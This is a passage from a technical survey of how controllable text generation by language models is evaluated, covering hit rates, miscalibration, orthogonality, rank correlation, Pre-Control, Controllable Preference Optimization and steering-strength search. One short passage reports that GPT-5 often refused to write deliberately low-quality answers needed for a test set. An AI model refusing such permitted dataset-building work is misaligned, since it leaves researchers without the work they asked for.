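Real attributes are not independent. If hits on helpfulness and correctness always came together, five attributes would behave like four independent ones, and a 70% hit rate on each would give a joint rate of 24%. Without any assumption about independence, the joint rate could be anywhere from 0 to 70%. Readers can't calculate the joint rate from the separate rates, so a paper needs to report both.

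Hit rates also differ in which responses they count. Zhang and colleagues exclude responses that were on target before steering, and divide the number of new hits by the number of earlier misses. If 20 of 100 unsteered responses hit the target and steering fixes 8 of the other 80, their success rate is 10%, though 28 of the 100 final responses are on target. This avoids crediting the control method for hits that the model would have produced anyway. It is also part of the reason their rates on HelpSteer2 targets are all below 10%. But this rate can't show how often steering would push an on-target response off target. A user applying the method this way would also have to grade each unsteered response first.

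### Tolerances

A looser rule accepts any response whose scores are all within a stated distance of their targets. With a tolerance of one point, [4, 3, 4, 2, 3] is a hit. Researchers also compare raters this way. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), for example, reports the share of sessions on which two ratings differ by at most one point.

A one-point tolerance is defensible because people often differ by a point on the HelpSteer scales, but one point is a lot on a scale with five levels. If a test spread its verbosity targets evenly from 0 to 4, a model that always wrote at verbosity 2 would hit 60% of them, because it would be within one point of 1, 2 and 3. Its exact hit rate would be 20%. The tolerance also makes targets in the middle of the scale easier to reach, because three scores are within a point of 2 and only two are within a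 point of 4.

If the grader outputs decimals, rounding them to the nearest whole number amounts to a tolerance of half a point, so a score of 2.4 meets a target of 2 but a score of 2.6 misses it. Reporting the hit rate at several tolerances, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1 point, shows how much the result depends on the tolerance chosen.

### Undershoot, overshoot and side effects

None of these measures accounts for the starting point. If the unsteered response already scored [4, 3, 4, 2, 3], the control method achieved nothing, but if it scored [1, 1, 2, 0, 0], the method produced most of the final scores. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, place the start, the target and the result in one space, with one dimension per attribute, each running from 0 to 1. They study rewriting, where the start is the user's original text.

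Let z₀ be the start, z* the target and ẑ the result. The requested change is z* − z₀, the actual change is ẑ − z₀, and the remaining gap is z* − ẑ. Chang and colleagues define three measures:

- **Steering error** is the length of the remaining gap, ‖z* − ẑ‖.
- **Miscalibration** is the part of the gap that lies along the requested direction, divided by the length of the requested change. It measures undershoot or overshoot.
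- **Orthogonality** is the part of the gap at right angles to the requested direction, divided by the length of the actual change. It measures side effects.

For example, the first dimension could be reading difficulty and the second formality. A text starts at (0.3, 0.4), and the user wants (0.7, 0.4). On the scale that Chang and colleagues use, the user is asking to move from roughly a sixth-grade to a tenth-grade reading level without changing the formality. The model produces a text at (0.6, 0.7).

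1. The requested change is (0.4, 0), with length 0.4.
2. The actual change is (0.3, 0.3), with length √(0.09 + 0.09) = 0.42.
3. The remaining gap is (0.1, −0.3), so the steering error is √(0.01 + 0.09) = 0.32.
4. The part along the requested direction is 0.1, so miscalibration is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25.
5. The part at right angles is 0.3, so orthogonality is 0.3 / 0.42 = 0.71.

The model made the text harder to read by three quarters of the requested amount, and it increased formality by as much as it increased difficulty. Orthogonality is the sine of the angle between the requested and actual changes. Here the angle is 45 degrees, so orthogonality is about 0.71.

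Chang and colleagues' miscalibration is never negative, so it doesn't distinguish undershoot from overshoot. A result of (0.8, 0.7) overshoots the target reading difficulty by the same amount, and has the same steering error and miscalibration. Its orthogonality is lower, at 0.51, because the same unwanted change is a smaller share of a larger movement. Anyone adjusting a control method should keep the sign, since undershoot and overshoot need opposite corrections.

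### How Chang and colleagues tested rewriting

The test uses four attributes, all calculated by fixed rules: reading difficulty (the Flesch-Kincaid grade), formality (a formula based on the share of nouns, pronouns, verbs and other parts of speech), variety of vocabulary, and word count. Each scale runs from 0 to 1, with its ends set so that 95% of a sample of 8,303 news articles, Reddit posts, novels and television recaps fall between them. For word count, 0 stands for 78 words and 1 for 1,509.

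They then chose 64 texts and gave each one 32 goals, making 2,048 tasks. Each goal requires changing three of the four attributes by 0.1 to 0.7 and keeping the fourth the same. They sampled the goals evenly because benchmarks built from real chats contain many requests such as "more formal and longer" and few such as "more formal but shorter".

The prompt describes the requested change in words instead of numbers. For example, it asks for a text that is "slightly" longer or "much" more formal, using "slightly" for changes below 0.2 and "much" for changes above 0.5. Before calculating the errors, Chang and colleagues sort both the requested and actual changes into these bins. This tolerance keeps the model from being penalized over the exact meaning of "slightly".

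Rules, rather than a model grader, calculate the scores, because a grader's errors could be mistaken for steering errors. Rules give the same result every time, and anyone can check the calculation. As a check on the rules, Llama 3.1 8B compared the original texts with their rewrites, and its judgments of the direction of change matched the rules in 67% of cases for variety of vocabulary and 84% for length. However, the rules measure only surface features. A model trained on these measures made one text less formal by adding filler words and interjections. The average sentence grew from 23 to 33 words, which raised the measured reading level from grade 9.9 to 12.6, though few readers would call the slangy version harder.

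### What they found

The median steering error was 0.452 for Llama 3.3 70B, the largest Llama model in the test, and 0.429 for GPT-4.1, compared with 0.770 for picking levels at random. Larger models were better calibrated, with median miscalibration falling from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for Llama 3.1 70B, but side effects hardly improved. Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest median orthogonality of any model, at 0.718.

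That figure needs some care because orthogonality measures uneven progress on the requested changes as well as changes to other attributes. Suppose a user wants a text to be harder to read and more formal by equal amounts, but the model only makes it more formal. The change is 45 degrees off the requested direction, so orthogonality is 0.71, even though no other attribute has changed. Each goal in the main test involves three attributes, so some of the reported side effects are probably uneven progress of this kind.

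Other results show true side effects. When Chang and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B for a harder text without specifying formality, the text tended to become more formal too. The model also did worse when a request went against this tendency, with a steering error of 0.535 when reading difficulty and formality were meant to move in opposite directions, compared with 0.404 when they were meant to move in the same direction.

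They tried three remedies:

- **Prompting.** For Llama 3.1 8B, adding specific editing instructions and dropping the order to change nothing else lowered median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444. Orthogonality stayed high under every prompt.
- **Best-of-N sampling.** The model writes N versions and the program keeps the one with the lowest steering error. With four versions, Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.404, better than a single attempt by any larger model. Good rewrites are therefore within its abilities but rare. Each further doubling of N lowered the median error by at most 0.031.
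- **Reinforcement learning.** Chang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with the steering error as a penalty, on a simpler task with only reading difficulty and formality, where each request changes one of the two.

The table shows averages for the simpler task, on 1,024 requests involving texts the model had not seen in training. These averages aren't comparable with the medians above.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
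|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained on steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained on miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained on orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Before training, the model has few side effects, mostly because it changes the text so little. A model that leaves the text alone gets a miscalibration of 1, and this one copied the original word for word in 13% of cases. After training, it stopped copying and came much closer to the targets, with about the same orthogonality as before. The last two rows show why the two parts belong together. A model trained on only one of them gets worse on the other, and ranking the models by orthogonality alone would put the worst one first.

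Training also nearly removed the difference in side effects between requests that move both attributes in the same direction and requests that move them in opposite directions, mainly because results on the easier, same-direction requests got worse. Orthogonality worsened from 0.216 to 0.322 on those requests and barely improved on the opposite-direction ones, from 0.330 to 0.317. Chang and colleagues nonetheless count the smaller difference as better control of each attribute.

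A single figure for side effects can also hide which attribute suffered. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) scales eleven kinds of damage to a common range and averages them, so total failure on one and no damage on the other ten would score only 0.09 out of 1. The paper also found that methods rank differently depending on the kind of damage. Listing the change in each HelpSteer attribute's score is simple enough and avoids the problem.

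### Calibration and consistency across levels

A user who can set an attribute to any level also needs to know whether the control works over its whole range. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs*, tested this with ten settings, from 0 to 9, for anger, happiness, formality, understandability and conciseness. They measured conciseness by counting words. For the other four attributes they had no rubric scale, so they built one from comparisons:

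1. GPT-4 reads two responses and picks the one with more of the attribute, such as the angrier one.
2. The Elo system, best known from chess, turns many such choices into a rating for each response. A lead of 100 rating points corresponds to a 64% chance of being picked.
3. To save comparisons, Zhou and colleagues first rate a library of 300 sentences thoroughly, then compare each new response only with sentences of similar rating.

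On the anger scale, "Let's work on this issue together" is near the bottom, with a typical rating of 860, and "I won't tolerate this madness!" is near the top, at 2,134. When people compared pairs of sentences themselves, their choices closely matched the odds that the ratings predict.

The paper's abstract names range, calibration and consistency as the things to measure. The **range** is the span of ratings that the settings should cover, which Zhou and colleagues fix in advance for each attribute after inspecting the library. They space the expected ratings evenly over it:

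r*_c = R_min + (c / 9) × (R_max − R_min),

where c is the setting. If the range for anger ran from 860 to 2,134, a request for level 3 should produce a rating of about 1,285.

**Calibration** is the average distance between the expected rating and the mean rating actually reached at each setting:

Mean-MAE = (1/10) Σ |r_c − r*_c|.

The printed formula doesn't divide by the number of settings, but the text describes an average. **Consistency** is the standard deviation of the ratings at one setting, averaged over the settings. It shows whether the same request gives similar results for different questions. GPT-4 Turbo also scores the responses for relevance, to check that they still answer the question.

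Calibration and consistency have to be considered together, because Mean-MAE averages the responses before comparing them with the target. If the target is 2, equal numbers of 1s and 3s would give an error of zero. GPT-4 showed a milder version of this when Zhou and colleagues prompted it for anger. Its calibration error was 0.51, but the standard deviation of its responses was about twice as large, at 1.03. Both figures appear to be in steps of the ten-level scale.

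These results depend on carefully chosen wording. For each model and attribute, Zhou and colleagues tested 20 descriptions of intensity on separate questions and kept the ten that worked best. GPT-4's calibration error for anger was 0.51 with the descriptions chosen for it, 0.85 with those chosen for other models, and 1.00 with a fixed list of phrases such as "somewhat" and "extremely". A control can therefore be poorly calibrated simply because its settings are mislabeled, which is easier to fix than inconsistency.

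Elo ratings have no fixed meaning outside the set of texts being compared, so they can't show whether a response is a 2 on the HelpSteer scale for verbosity. A researcher could connect Elo ratings to that scale by adding responses with known human scores to the set.

Range is also a useful result in itself. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) steers two traits at once and measures how far the first can move and how much its score depends on the setting of the second. A control with a wide range and low sensitivity lets a user set one trait without readjusting the other.

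### Why rank correlation is not enough

Many papers measure control by the correlation between the requested and measured levels. Suppose a model receives requests for verbosity 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and its responses score 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 2.4. The scores are in the right order and rise linearly with the requests, so Spearman's and Pearson's correlations are both 1. Yet every score misses its target, and the mean absolute error is 1.12 points. A model that always wrote at verbosity 2, whatever the request, would have an error of 1.2, which is only slightly worse.

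The line through these points is

score = 2 + 0.1 × request,

whereas perfect control would give an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. The slope reveals what the correlation misses, namely that a full step in the request changes the response by only a tenth of a point. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) reports slopes of this kind for sliders with seven levels. A slope is not sufficient either, since a model that always overshoots by one point also has a slope of 1.

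Something similar to the invented example happened in *You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample* (2026), which asked models for text with a given valence (how pleasant or unpleasant the emotion is). The rank correlation between request and result was 0.84, but the gain, roughly the change achieved per unit requested, was only 0.26, so requests for strong emotion produced nearly neutral text. According to the paper, this is why evaluations based on correlation had missed the problem.

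In *REPQA*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in answers to patients' questions. They asked four models to write at reading grades 6, 9, 12 and 15. Higher requested grades led to harder text, with rank correlations of about 0.34 to 0.57, but the answers fell short of the requested grades, and the gap was larger at higher grades.

Whether correlation is the right measure depends on the claim. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) compares nine prompted levels of a trait with scores on a personality questionnaire, and uses rank correlation because the levels have an order but no fixed spacing. This is suitable for testing whether a prompt for more extraversion produces more of it. *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts* (2025) takes correlations mostly above 0.85 as evidence for a stronger claim, that models reach the intensity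 values they are given. These correlations suggest that higher targets tend to produce higher scores, but the scores could still be far from the targets.

Cosine similarity has a related weakness, because it compares the direction of two lists of numbers and ignores their size. A text whose features all differ from the average by a tenth of the right amount still gets a perfect 1. *Can LLMs Control Readability?* (Rabih, Qwaider and Briscoe, 2026) used it to test whether GPT-4o can write Arabic essays at the six levels of the European language framework, from A1 for beginners to C2. The best prompt reached 0.99 for readability, which the paper describes as near-perfect agreement, and 0.91 over all linguistic features. But for B1, the lower intermediate level, the similarity over the same features was −0.23, because the essays resembled B2. The negative value may exaggerate the error, since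 B1 is close to the average of all the levels and a small shift is enough to reverse the direction.

### Which measure answers which question

| Question | Measure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| How far are the scores from the target? | Summed or mean absolute distance | Which attributes are off, and in which direction |
| How often does a response meet the whole request? | Exact or tolerant hit rate | How bad the misses are |
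| Does the model do too little or too much? | Miscalibration, with its sign | Changes to other attributes |
| Does anything else change? | The change in each attribute that should stay the same | Progress on the requested attributes |
| Does each setting give the right level on average? | Mean-MAE | Variation between responses |
| Does the same setting give similar results each time? | Standard deviation at each setting | Whether the level is right |
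| Do higher requests give higher scores? | Rank correlation | The levels themselves |
| How much does the score change per step? | Slope | A constant error, and variation between responses |

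## How often do models hit the scores they are asked for?

Zhang and colleagues tested the running example most directly, using Pre-Control to steer two small models towards [4, 4, 4, 2, 2]. Of the responses that had missed this target, about 8% reached all five scores after steering. Putting the scores in the prompt worked for about 5%. Results for other targets ranged from 2% to 31%, mostly depending on how often the model already wrote responses with those scores.

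### How Pre-Control works

Pre-Control has to steer the model while it is still generating a response, but a grader can only score a finished one, so Zhang and colleagues train a small neural network to predict the final scores. At each token, the network takes h, the activations in the model's last layer, and outputs a predicted score from 0 to 1 for each attribute.

The training data consist of one response per training prompt, with scores from ArmoRM. A response has only one set of final scores, and its first few words say little about them. To train the predictions for early tokens, Zhang and colleagues use temporal-difference learning, a technique from reinforcement learning in which later predictions help to train earlier ones. At token t, the network learns to output

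G_t = (1 − λ) Σ λⁿ⁻¹ V(h_{t+n}) + λᴺ r,

where V is the network's prediction, r is the score from ArmoRM, N is the number of steps left, n runs from 1 to N, and λ is 0.9. The weights add up to 1. With ten steps left, the real score has a weight of 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35, and the later predictions share the rest. With fifty steps left, its weight is only 0.005. The network then learns almost entirely from its own predictions for the next few dozen tokens, and information about the real score reaches the start of a response only after many rounds of training.

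Once the network is trained, steering works like this for every token:

1. The model processes the text so far and produces h.
2. The network predicts the five final scores from h.
3. The program calculates the squared error, Σ (V_k(h) − t_k)², where t_k is the target for attribute k. It then moves h a small step in the direction that reduces the error most.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the predictions are close enough to the target.
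5. The model chooses the next token from the changed h.

Suppose the target for verbosity is 0.5, which is a 2 on the HelpSteer scale. Step 3 changes h to lower the network's prediction if it is 0.7 or raise it if it is 0.4, and does nothing if it is already 0.5. An ordinary steering vector, by contrast, pushes in the same direction whatever the response looks like so far. However, Pre-Control changes only the last layer, so it affects the rest of the response only through the tokens it selects.

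The method takes little computing time. Training the network took 0.34 hours on one graphics processor, and writing the HelpSteer2 test responses with Llama took 0.09 hours, compared with 0.02 hours for prompting.

### How many responses reached all five scores

Zhang and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-4-mini, two models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. They used 519 prompts from HelpSteer2 and 1,000 from Code-UltraFeedback, a set of programming tasks with its own five attributes: efficiency, style, explanation, instruction-following and readability. ArmoRM scored the results, although it had also supplied the training scores.

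Pre-Control was compared with prompting and three other ways of changing activations. ITI adds the same vector throughout the response. MAT-Steer learns a separate vector for each attribute. RE-Control, like Pre-Control, trains a network to predict scores, but uses it to raise them without a target.

The last three columns show the share of earlier misses that became exact hits. "Best other method" is the best of ITI, MAT-Steer and RE-Control.

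| Target | Model | Already on target (estimate) | Prompting | Best other method | Pre-Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 [4, 4, 4, 2, 2] | Llama | 18% | 5.4% | 5.4% | 8.0% |
| | Phi | 19% | 5.2% | 5.7% | 8.3% |
| HelpSteer2 [3, 3, 3, 2, 2] | Llama | 7% | 2.5% | 5.8% | 6.6% |
| | Phi | 7% | 5.2% | 8.7% | 9.1% |
| HelpSteer2 [4, 4, 4, 3, 3] | Llama | 4% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| HelpSteer2 [4, 3, 4, 2, 3] | Phi | 3% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 2.2% |
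| Code [3, 3, 3, 3, 3] | Llama | 32% | 6.8% | 13.6% | 17.5% |
| | Phi | unclear | 9.5% | 18.9% | 26.2% or 24.1% |
| Code [2, 2, 2, 2, 2] | Llama | 21% | 6.1% | 16.7% | 30.7% |
| | Phi | unclear | 2.2% | 8.4% | 22.3% or 24.8% |
| Code [2, 3, 3, 2, 3] | Llama | 3% | 1.9% | 2.1% | 2.8% |
| Code [2, 3, 2, 2, 3] | Phi | 2% | 0.7% | 2.5% | 2.7% |

Two of the Phi results have two values because the main results in the paper differ from its full results.

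The third column is an estimate from the published percentages, which are consistent with only certain whole-number counts. For Llama and [4, 4, 4, 2, 2], the rates of 7.96% for Pre-Control, 5.39% for prompting and 3.75% for ITI correspond to 34, 23 and 16 of the 427 responses that initially missed the target. The other 92 of the 519 responses must have been on target already.

Pre-Control's gain over prompting is small. It fixed 11 more responses than prompting did, a difference that could be due to chance. The result for Phi makes this less likely, because Pre-Control also did better there, with 35 hits out of 421 compared with 22 for prompting. If a user graded all 519 of Llama's responses and steered only the misses with Pre-Control, 126 (24%) would end up on target. The figure would be 22% with prompting and 18% with no steering, so most of the responses on target would be ones the model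 wrote without help.

The average distance from [4, 4, 4, 2, 2] also hardly changed, falling from 2.19 to 2.16 points for Llama and from 2.46 to 2.41 for Phi. If the distances use whole scores, a response that becomes an exact hit gets at least one point closer, so Llama's 34 hits alone should have lowered its average by 0.08. Since it fell by only 0.03, the other responses must have moved slightly away from the target on average.

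### Common and rare combinations

Pre-Control works best on score combinations that the model often produces anyway. On the code tasks, about 32% of Llama's unsteered responses scored 3 on every attribute and 21% scored 2 on every attribute. These two targets have Llama's highest hit rates. For the all-2 target, the average distance from the target also fell from 2.95 to 1.95, so the method moved many responses closer to the target without making them exact hits.

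The hit rate falls below 3% when the requested levels differ between the code attributes, probably because ArmoRM's code scores mostly rise and fall together. A model can get from all 3s to all 2s by writing slightly worse code overall, but [2, 3, 3, 2, 3] requires it to lower two scores and keep the other three. Rare combinations are also hard to hit on HelpSteer2. Asking for one more point each of complexity and verbosity, [4, 4, 4, 3, 3] instead of [4, 4, 4, 2, 2], reduced Llama's hit rate from 8.0% to 1.8%, or 9 of 498 responses.

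This matters because precise control is most useful for rare combinations, and a user who only wants common ones has little need for a control method. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for steering with concepts instead of scores. Steering towards a broad concept usually worked without harming the text, but most methods did poorly when the target was a specific requirement about wording.

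Pre-Control's lead over other methods is also smaller than it may appear. Zhang and colleagues report an improvement of up to 5.1 times over the best baseline, but this ratio matches Pre-Control's advantage over prompting on Llama's all-2 code target. MAT-Steer was the best alternative on that target, with a success rate of 16.7%, and Pre-Control's rate was 1.8 times as high. On [3, 3, 3, 2, 2], MAT-Steer came within a percentage point of Pre-Control for both models.

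Repeated attempts help more than the choice of method. In a further test on HelpSteer2, Zhang and colleagues gave the model its previous response, asked it to answer the question again, and steered it again. After three rounds, just under a fifth of the responses that had first missed the higher of the two main targets had reached it, nearly 80 in all. Prompting and RE-Control stopped improving after the second round.

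In one example from the paper, a user asks for a command that creates an account in Airflow, a program for scheduling data tasks. The unsteered response is a bare command that scores [4, 4, 4, 1, 1]. The steered response explains each part of the command and hits its target of [4, 4, 4, 2, 2] exactly. However, it also replaces `airflow users create` with `airflow create_user` and leaves out the first and last name. The user had asked only for more detail, but the instructions changed too, and the correctness score stayed at 4.

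### Adding a second attribute

A model might miss a target for five attributes because each attribute is hard to control, or because controlling one interferes with the others. In *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026) separated these causes by asking for one attribute and then adding a second. They tested only prompting, mainly on Llama 3.2 11B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 14B.

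The models had to write arguments for a claim, continue short stories, and turn structured data into sentences, with 75 examples of each task. The prompt specified a level of humour, persuasiveness, clarity, politeness, assertiveness or formality from 0 to 4. It defined 0 as the absence of the attribute and 4 as as much of it as possible, but did not define the levels in between.

For each example, the model wrote five texts, one per level. GPT-4.1 then compared every pair and picked the text with more of the attribute. It did this once in each order, because judges can favour a text for its position. Position had affected the rankings in an earlier trial, where two other judges ranked all five texts at once. In one setting, a judge put the first text it was shown in last place 72.5% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance.

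The choices rank the five texts, and the result is the rank correlation between this ranking and the requested order. The correlation is 0.9 if the model swaps two neighbouring levels and gets the rest right, and −1 if it reverses the whole order.

Labroo and colleagues repeated this with a second attribute in the prompt. In one version, the second attribute had the same level in all five texts, and they averaged the results over its five levels. In the other, its level was random for each text. The table shows the correlation for the first attribute when it was alone in the prompt, when the second was fixed, and when the second was random.

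| First attribute (second) and task | Llama 11B | Gemma 12B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humour (persuasiveness), structured data | 0.73 / 0.31 / 0.17 | 0.94 / 0.88 / 0.79 | 0.90 / 0.84 / 0.81 |
| Formality (assertiveness), stories | 0.93 / 0.77 / 0.77 | 1.00 / 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.98 / 0.96 / 0.96 |
| Clarity (politeness), stories | 0.45 / −0.01 / −0.07 | 0.92 / 0.35 / 0.29 | 0.89 / 0.74 / 0.64 |
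| Clarity (politeness), arguments | −0.02 / 0.02 / −0.05 | 0.52 / 0.02 / 0.12 | 0.65 / 0.64 / 0.63 |

Llama could write funnier sentences on request, but when the prompt also asked for a random level of persuasiveness, their humour correlated only weakly with the humour level requested. This correlation fell much less for Gemma and Qwen. Across all models, tasks and attributes in the main test, asking for a random level of a second attribute significantly lowered the correlation in 47 of 54 comparisons.

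The judge could cause part of the drop in the random version. If it tends to score persuasive texts as less funny, changes in persuasiveness will alter its humour ranking even when the model did what the user asked. This can't explain as much of the drop in the fixed version, where all five texts should be equally persuasive. Llama's correlation for humour still fell from 0.73 to 0.31 in that version.

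Clarity was hard to control even when it was the only attribute being controlled. This may be partly because low clarity requires a model to write badly on purpose. The structured data are also very short, such as a basketball player's name and the team "Georgia", and leave little room for five levels of clarity.

An average over several levels can hide the combinations that fail. When Gemma described structured data, its correlation for assertiveness was 0.95 when assertiveness was controlled alone and averaged 0.72 when formality was also fixed. The correlation was 0.85 or higher when the requested formality was 2, 3 or 4, but only 0.28 when it was 0, so Gemma could hardly control assertiveness in very informal sentences. Its correlation for politeness was 0.94 in texts with the highest level of clarity and 0.42 in texts with the lowest. A user who tests only a few combinations could easily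 miss such gaps.

Labroo and colleagues also tested three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, about the size of those Zhang and colleagues steered. These usually did worse. Even without a second attribute, the correlation for humour in stories was 0.17 for Phi and 0.30 for Llama. But size doesn't explain everything, since the 4-billion-parameter Gemma had very different results within structured data. Its correlation for persuasiveness was still 0.94 when humour was random, but its correlation for formality fell from 0.90 to 0.12 when assertiveness was random.

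Rank correlations don't measure how often a model hits its exact target score, but sample texts from Llama suggest that the levels were often wrong even when their order was roughly right. When asked for an argument about online privacy at humour levels 1 and 2, Llama began both versions with nearly the same two sentences, including the same joke about wearing a neon sign. When asked for no humour and a persuasiveness of 3, it compared online tracking to "a real-life episode of 'Big Brother,' minus the cool prize money".

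The human check on the judge, GPT-4.1, was small. Three people each marked whether they agreed, partly agreed or disagreed with six of its rankings, and their agreement came to 14 points out of 18. They saw the judge's ranking first, which may have raised their agreement.

### An early method that trained on requested levels

*Controllable Preference Optimization* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2024) penalised distance from a requested score before Pre-Control did. It trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to follow labels in its prompt, such as "Helpfulness: 5". The labels covered helpfulness and honesty, each from 1 to 5, and harmlessness, which was either on or off.

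The training had two stages. The first was ordinary fine-tuning on responses with their labels, much as in SteerLM. The second used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which shows a model two responses and makes the better one more likely. Guo and colleagues changed what counts as better. For each attribute i, a response earns

- −λ|p_i − c_i| if the user requested a level c_i, where p_i is the response's score;
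- p_i if the user did not request a level.

The response with the higher weighted total wins. Suppose a user asks for a helpfulness score of 3 and sets no target for honesty. Response A scores 5 for helpfulness and B scores 3, and both score 4 for honesty. With λ = 0.5 and equal weights, A gets −0.5 × 2 + 4 = 3 and B gets 0 + 4 = 4. B wins because it is closer to the requested helpfulness, even though A is more helpful.

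Guo and colleagues tested the trained model by requesting each level of helpfulness on the MT-Bench questions and having GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 10. They ran the same test after fine-tuning alone and after fine-tuning plus ordinary DPO.

| Requested helpfulness | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on labels | 4.48 | 5.55 | 6.11 | 6.50 | 6.63 |
| Fine-tuning, then ordinary DPO | 6.46 | 6.53 | 6.51 | 6.81 | 6.83 |
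| Fine-tuning, then their version of DPO | 1.29 | 2.12 | 5.33 | 6.87 | 6.92 |

Ordinary DPO almost removed the control the model had learned, because it rewards the better response whatever level the user requested. The new version widened the range from about 2 points to more than 5, but the steps were uneven. Raising the requested level from 2 to 3 increased the average score by 3.2 points, but going from 4 to 5 added only 0.05. The model may have reached the limit of its ability, since the same base model scored 6.53 after ordinary fine-tuning without labels.

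For honesty, the average grades for requests of 1 to 5 were 5.36, 6.86, 6.32, 8.34 and 8.80, so a request for 3 produced less honest answers than a request for 2. The study doesn't give a hit rate. Its requests run from 1 to 5 and its grades from 1 to 10, with no rule for converting between them.

Guo and colleagues also had people score a sample of responses. The human averages were close to GPT-4's, for example 7.05 and 7.11 for helpfulness, and the study reports a "similarity" of more than 90% without defining it. GPT-4's averages in this check are the same as its averages for the highest settings in the main results. The check therefore supports the scores for a request of 5 but gives little evidence of whether people would score a response as a 2 when the model was asked for a 2.

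### Newer commercial models

All the models in these three studies have 14 billion parameters or fewer, and none is among the strongest models of late 2026. A stronger model may well be better at judging what a verbosity of 2 looks like, so the 8% from Pre-Control is not a good estimate of what current models can do.

In *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation*, Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues (2026) tested how well cheaper commercial models write at a requested reading difficulty. They asked for passages of 300 or 600 words at one of five levels, each covering a range of US school grades: 6–8, 8–10, 10–12, 12–14 and 14–20. A program graded the passages by averaging four readability formulas, including Flesch-Kincaid.

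With a single prompt and no correction for difficulty, gpt-5-mini and gemini-3-flash each hit the requested range in 12 of 38 passages (31.6%), and grok-4.1-fast did so in 8 of 38 (21.1%). Length was much easier to control, with passages on average within about 7% to 12% of the requested word count, though the program requested a new passage when the length was too far off.

The errors in difficulty followed the same pattern for all three models. Passages at the two easiest levels were too easy by about 2 to 3 grades, and those at the two hardest levels were too hard by about 9 to 12. A request for level 3 produced text at roughly grade 17, the middle of the range for level 5. The models changed the difficulty in the right direction but exaggerated the differences between levels. Relabelling the levels could probably correct much of this, as it did for the badly chosen intensity phrases described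 earlier.

In a second test, the program corrected existing passages separately. If a passage's score fell outside the target range, the program had the model replace words or restructure sentences. It kept an edit only if the passage came closer to the target and retained enough of the original names, numbers and keywords. After at most five rounds, and fewer than two on average, gpt-5-mini hit 92.5% of its targets, grok-4.1-fast 98.8% and deepseek-v3.2 95.0%.

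The two tests are not strictly comparable, because the first started from scratch and the second from a finished passage. The program also kept editing until the score from its own formula hit the target, so a high success rate was likely. Still, the results show that models which usually miss a target on the first attempt can reach it with precise feedback. For helpfulness or coherence, a reward model or judge would have to score every draft, and its errors would affect the edits.

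More capable models can have a different problem with low targets. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes building a test set of answers at specified quality levels, including deliberately poor ones. GPT-5 often refused to write the answers or missed the requested quality, especially when it was low, so GPT-4o wrote them instead. A request for [4, 4, 4, 2, 2] avoids this problem because it asks for the highest quality, but a test of the whole scale must also ask for a correctness of 1. A model that misses that target may understand the scale but be unwilling to write a bad answer.

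## How is steering strength chosen, and what does it cost in coherence?

If the steering strength is too low, the response hardly changes, and if it is too high, the text becomes incoherent, sometimes without lowering the attribute score. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model steered towards using emojis while explaining machine learning. At a suitable strength, the model writes a normal definition with a few emojis, but at a higher strength it writes only emojis. A judge that checked only for emojis would accept both responses.

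Broken text can also produce a meaningless score. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes the steering of seven models that had learned to give wrong answers. A program compared each response with a correct and an incorrect reference answer and counted those closer to the incorrect one. The count changed with steering strength for all seven, but at high strengths many of the sampled responses were a word or short string repeated dozens of times. Such text contains no claims, so the count doesn't show whether the model became less honest.

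This is why most steering studies also score coherence, which steering can reduce sharply. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), which covers 50 behaviours, coherence averaged 49.3 out of 100 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Relevance to the question was 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two kinds of prompt.

### Searching for the highest coherent strength

Oozeer and colleagues use the coherence score to choose the strength. Their method, K-Steering, trains a small classifier to recognise styles in a model's activations, then moves the activations in the direction that makes the target styles more likely. Each combination of styles needs its own strength, and they look for the highest one that leaves the text coherent, so that the styles are as visible as possible. The search works as follows:

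1. Start with a wide range of strengths, typically 0.1 to 1,024.
2. Steer the model at a strength in the middle of the range and sample 20 responses.
3. Have the judge score the coherence of each response from 0 to 100. The strength fails if more than one response scores below a cut-off, which they set between 30 and 60.
4. Continue in the upper half of the range if the strength passed, or in the lower half if it failed.
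5. After 12 rounds, keep the highest strength that passed.

This takes far fewer responses than raising the strength in small steps, but 20 responses per round leave a lot to chance. If 10% of the responses at some strength are incoherent, the probability that at most one of 20 falls below the cut-off is

0.9²⁰ + 20 × 0.1 × 0.9¹⁹ = 0.39.

A strength that breaks one response in ten passes the coherence check 39% of the time, and one that breaks one in twenty fails it 26% of the time. If a strength passes by luck, the search never goes back to lower strengths. A user can guard against this by testing the final strength again on a larger sample.

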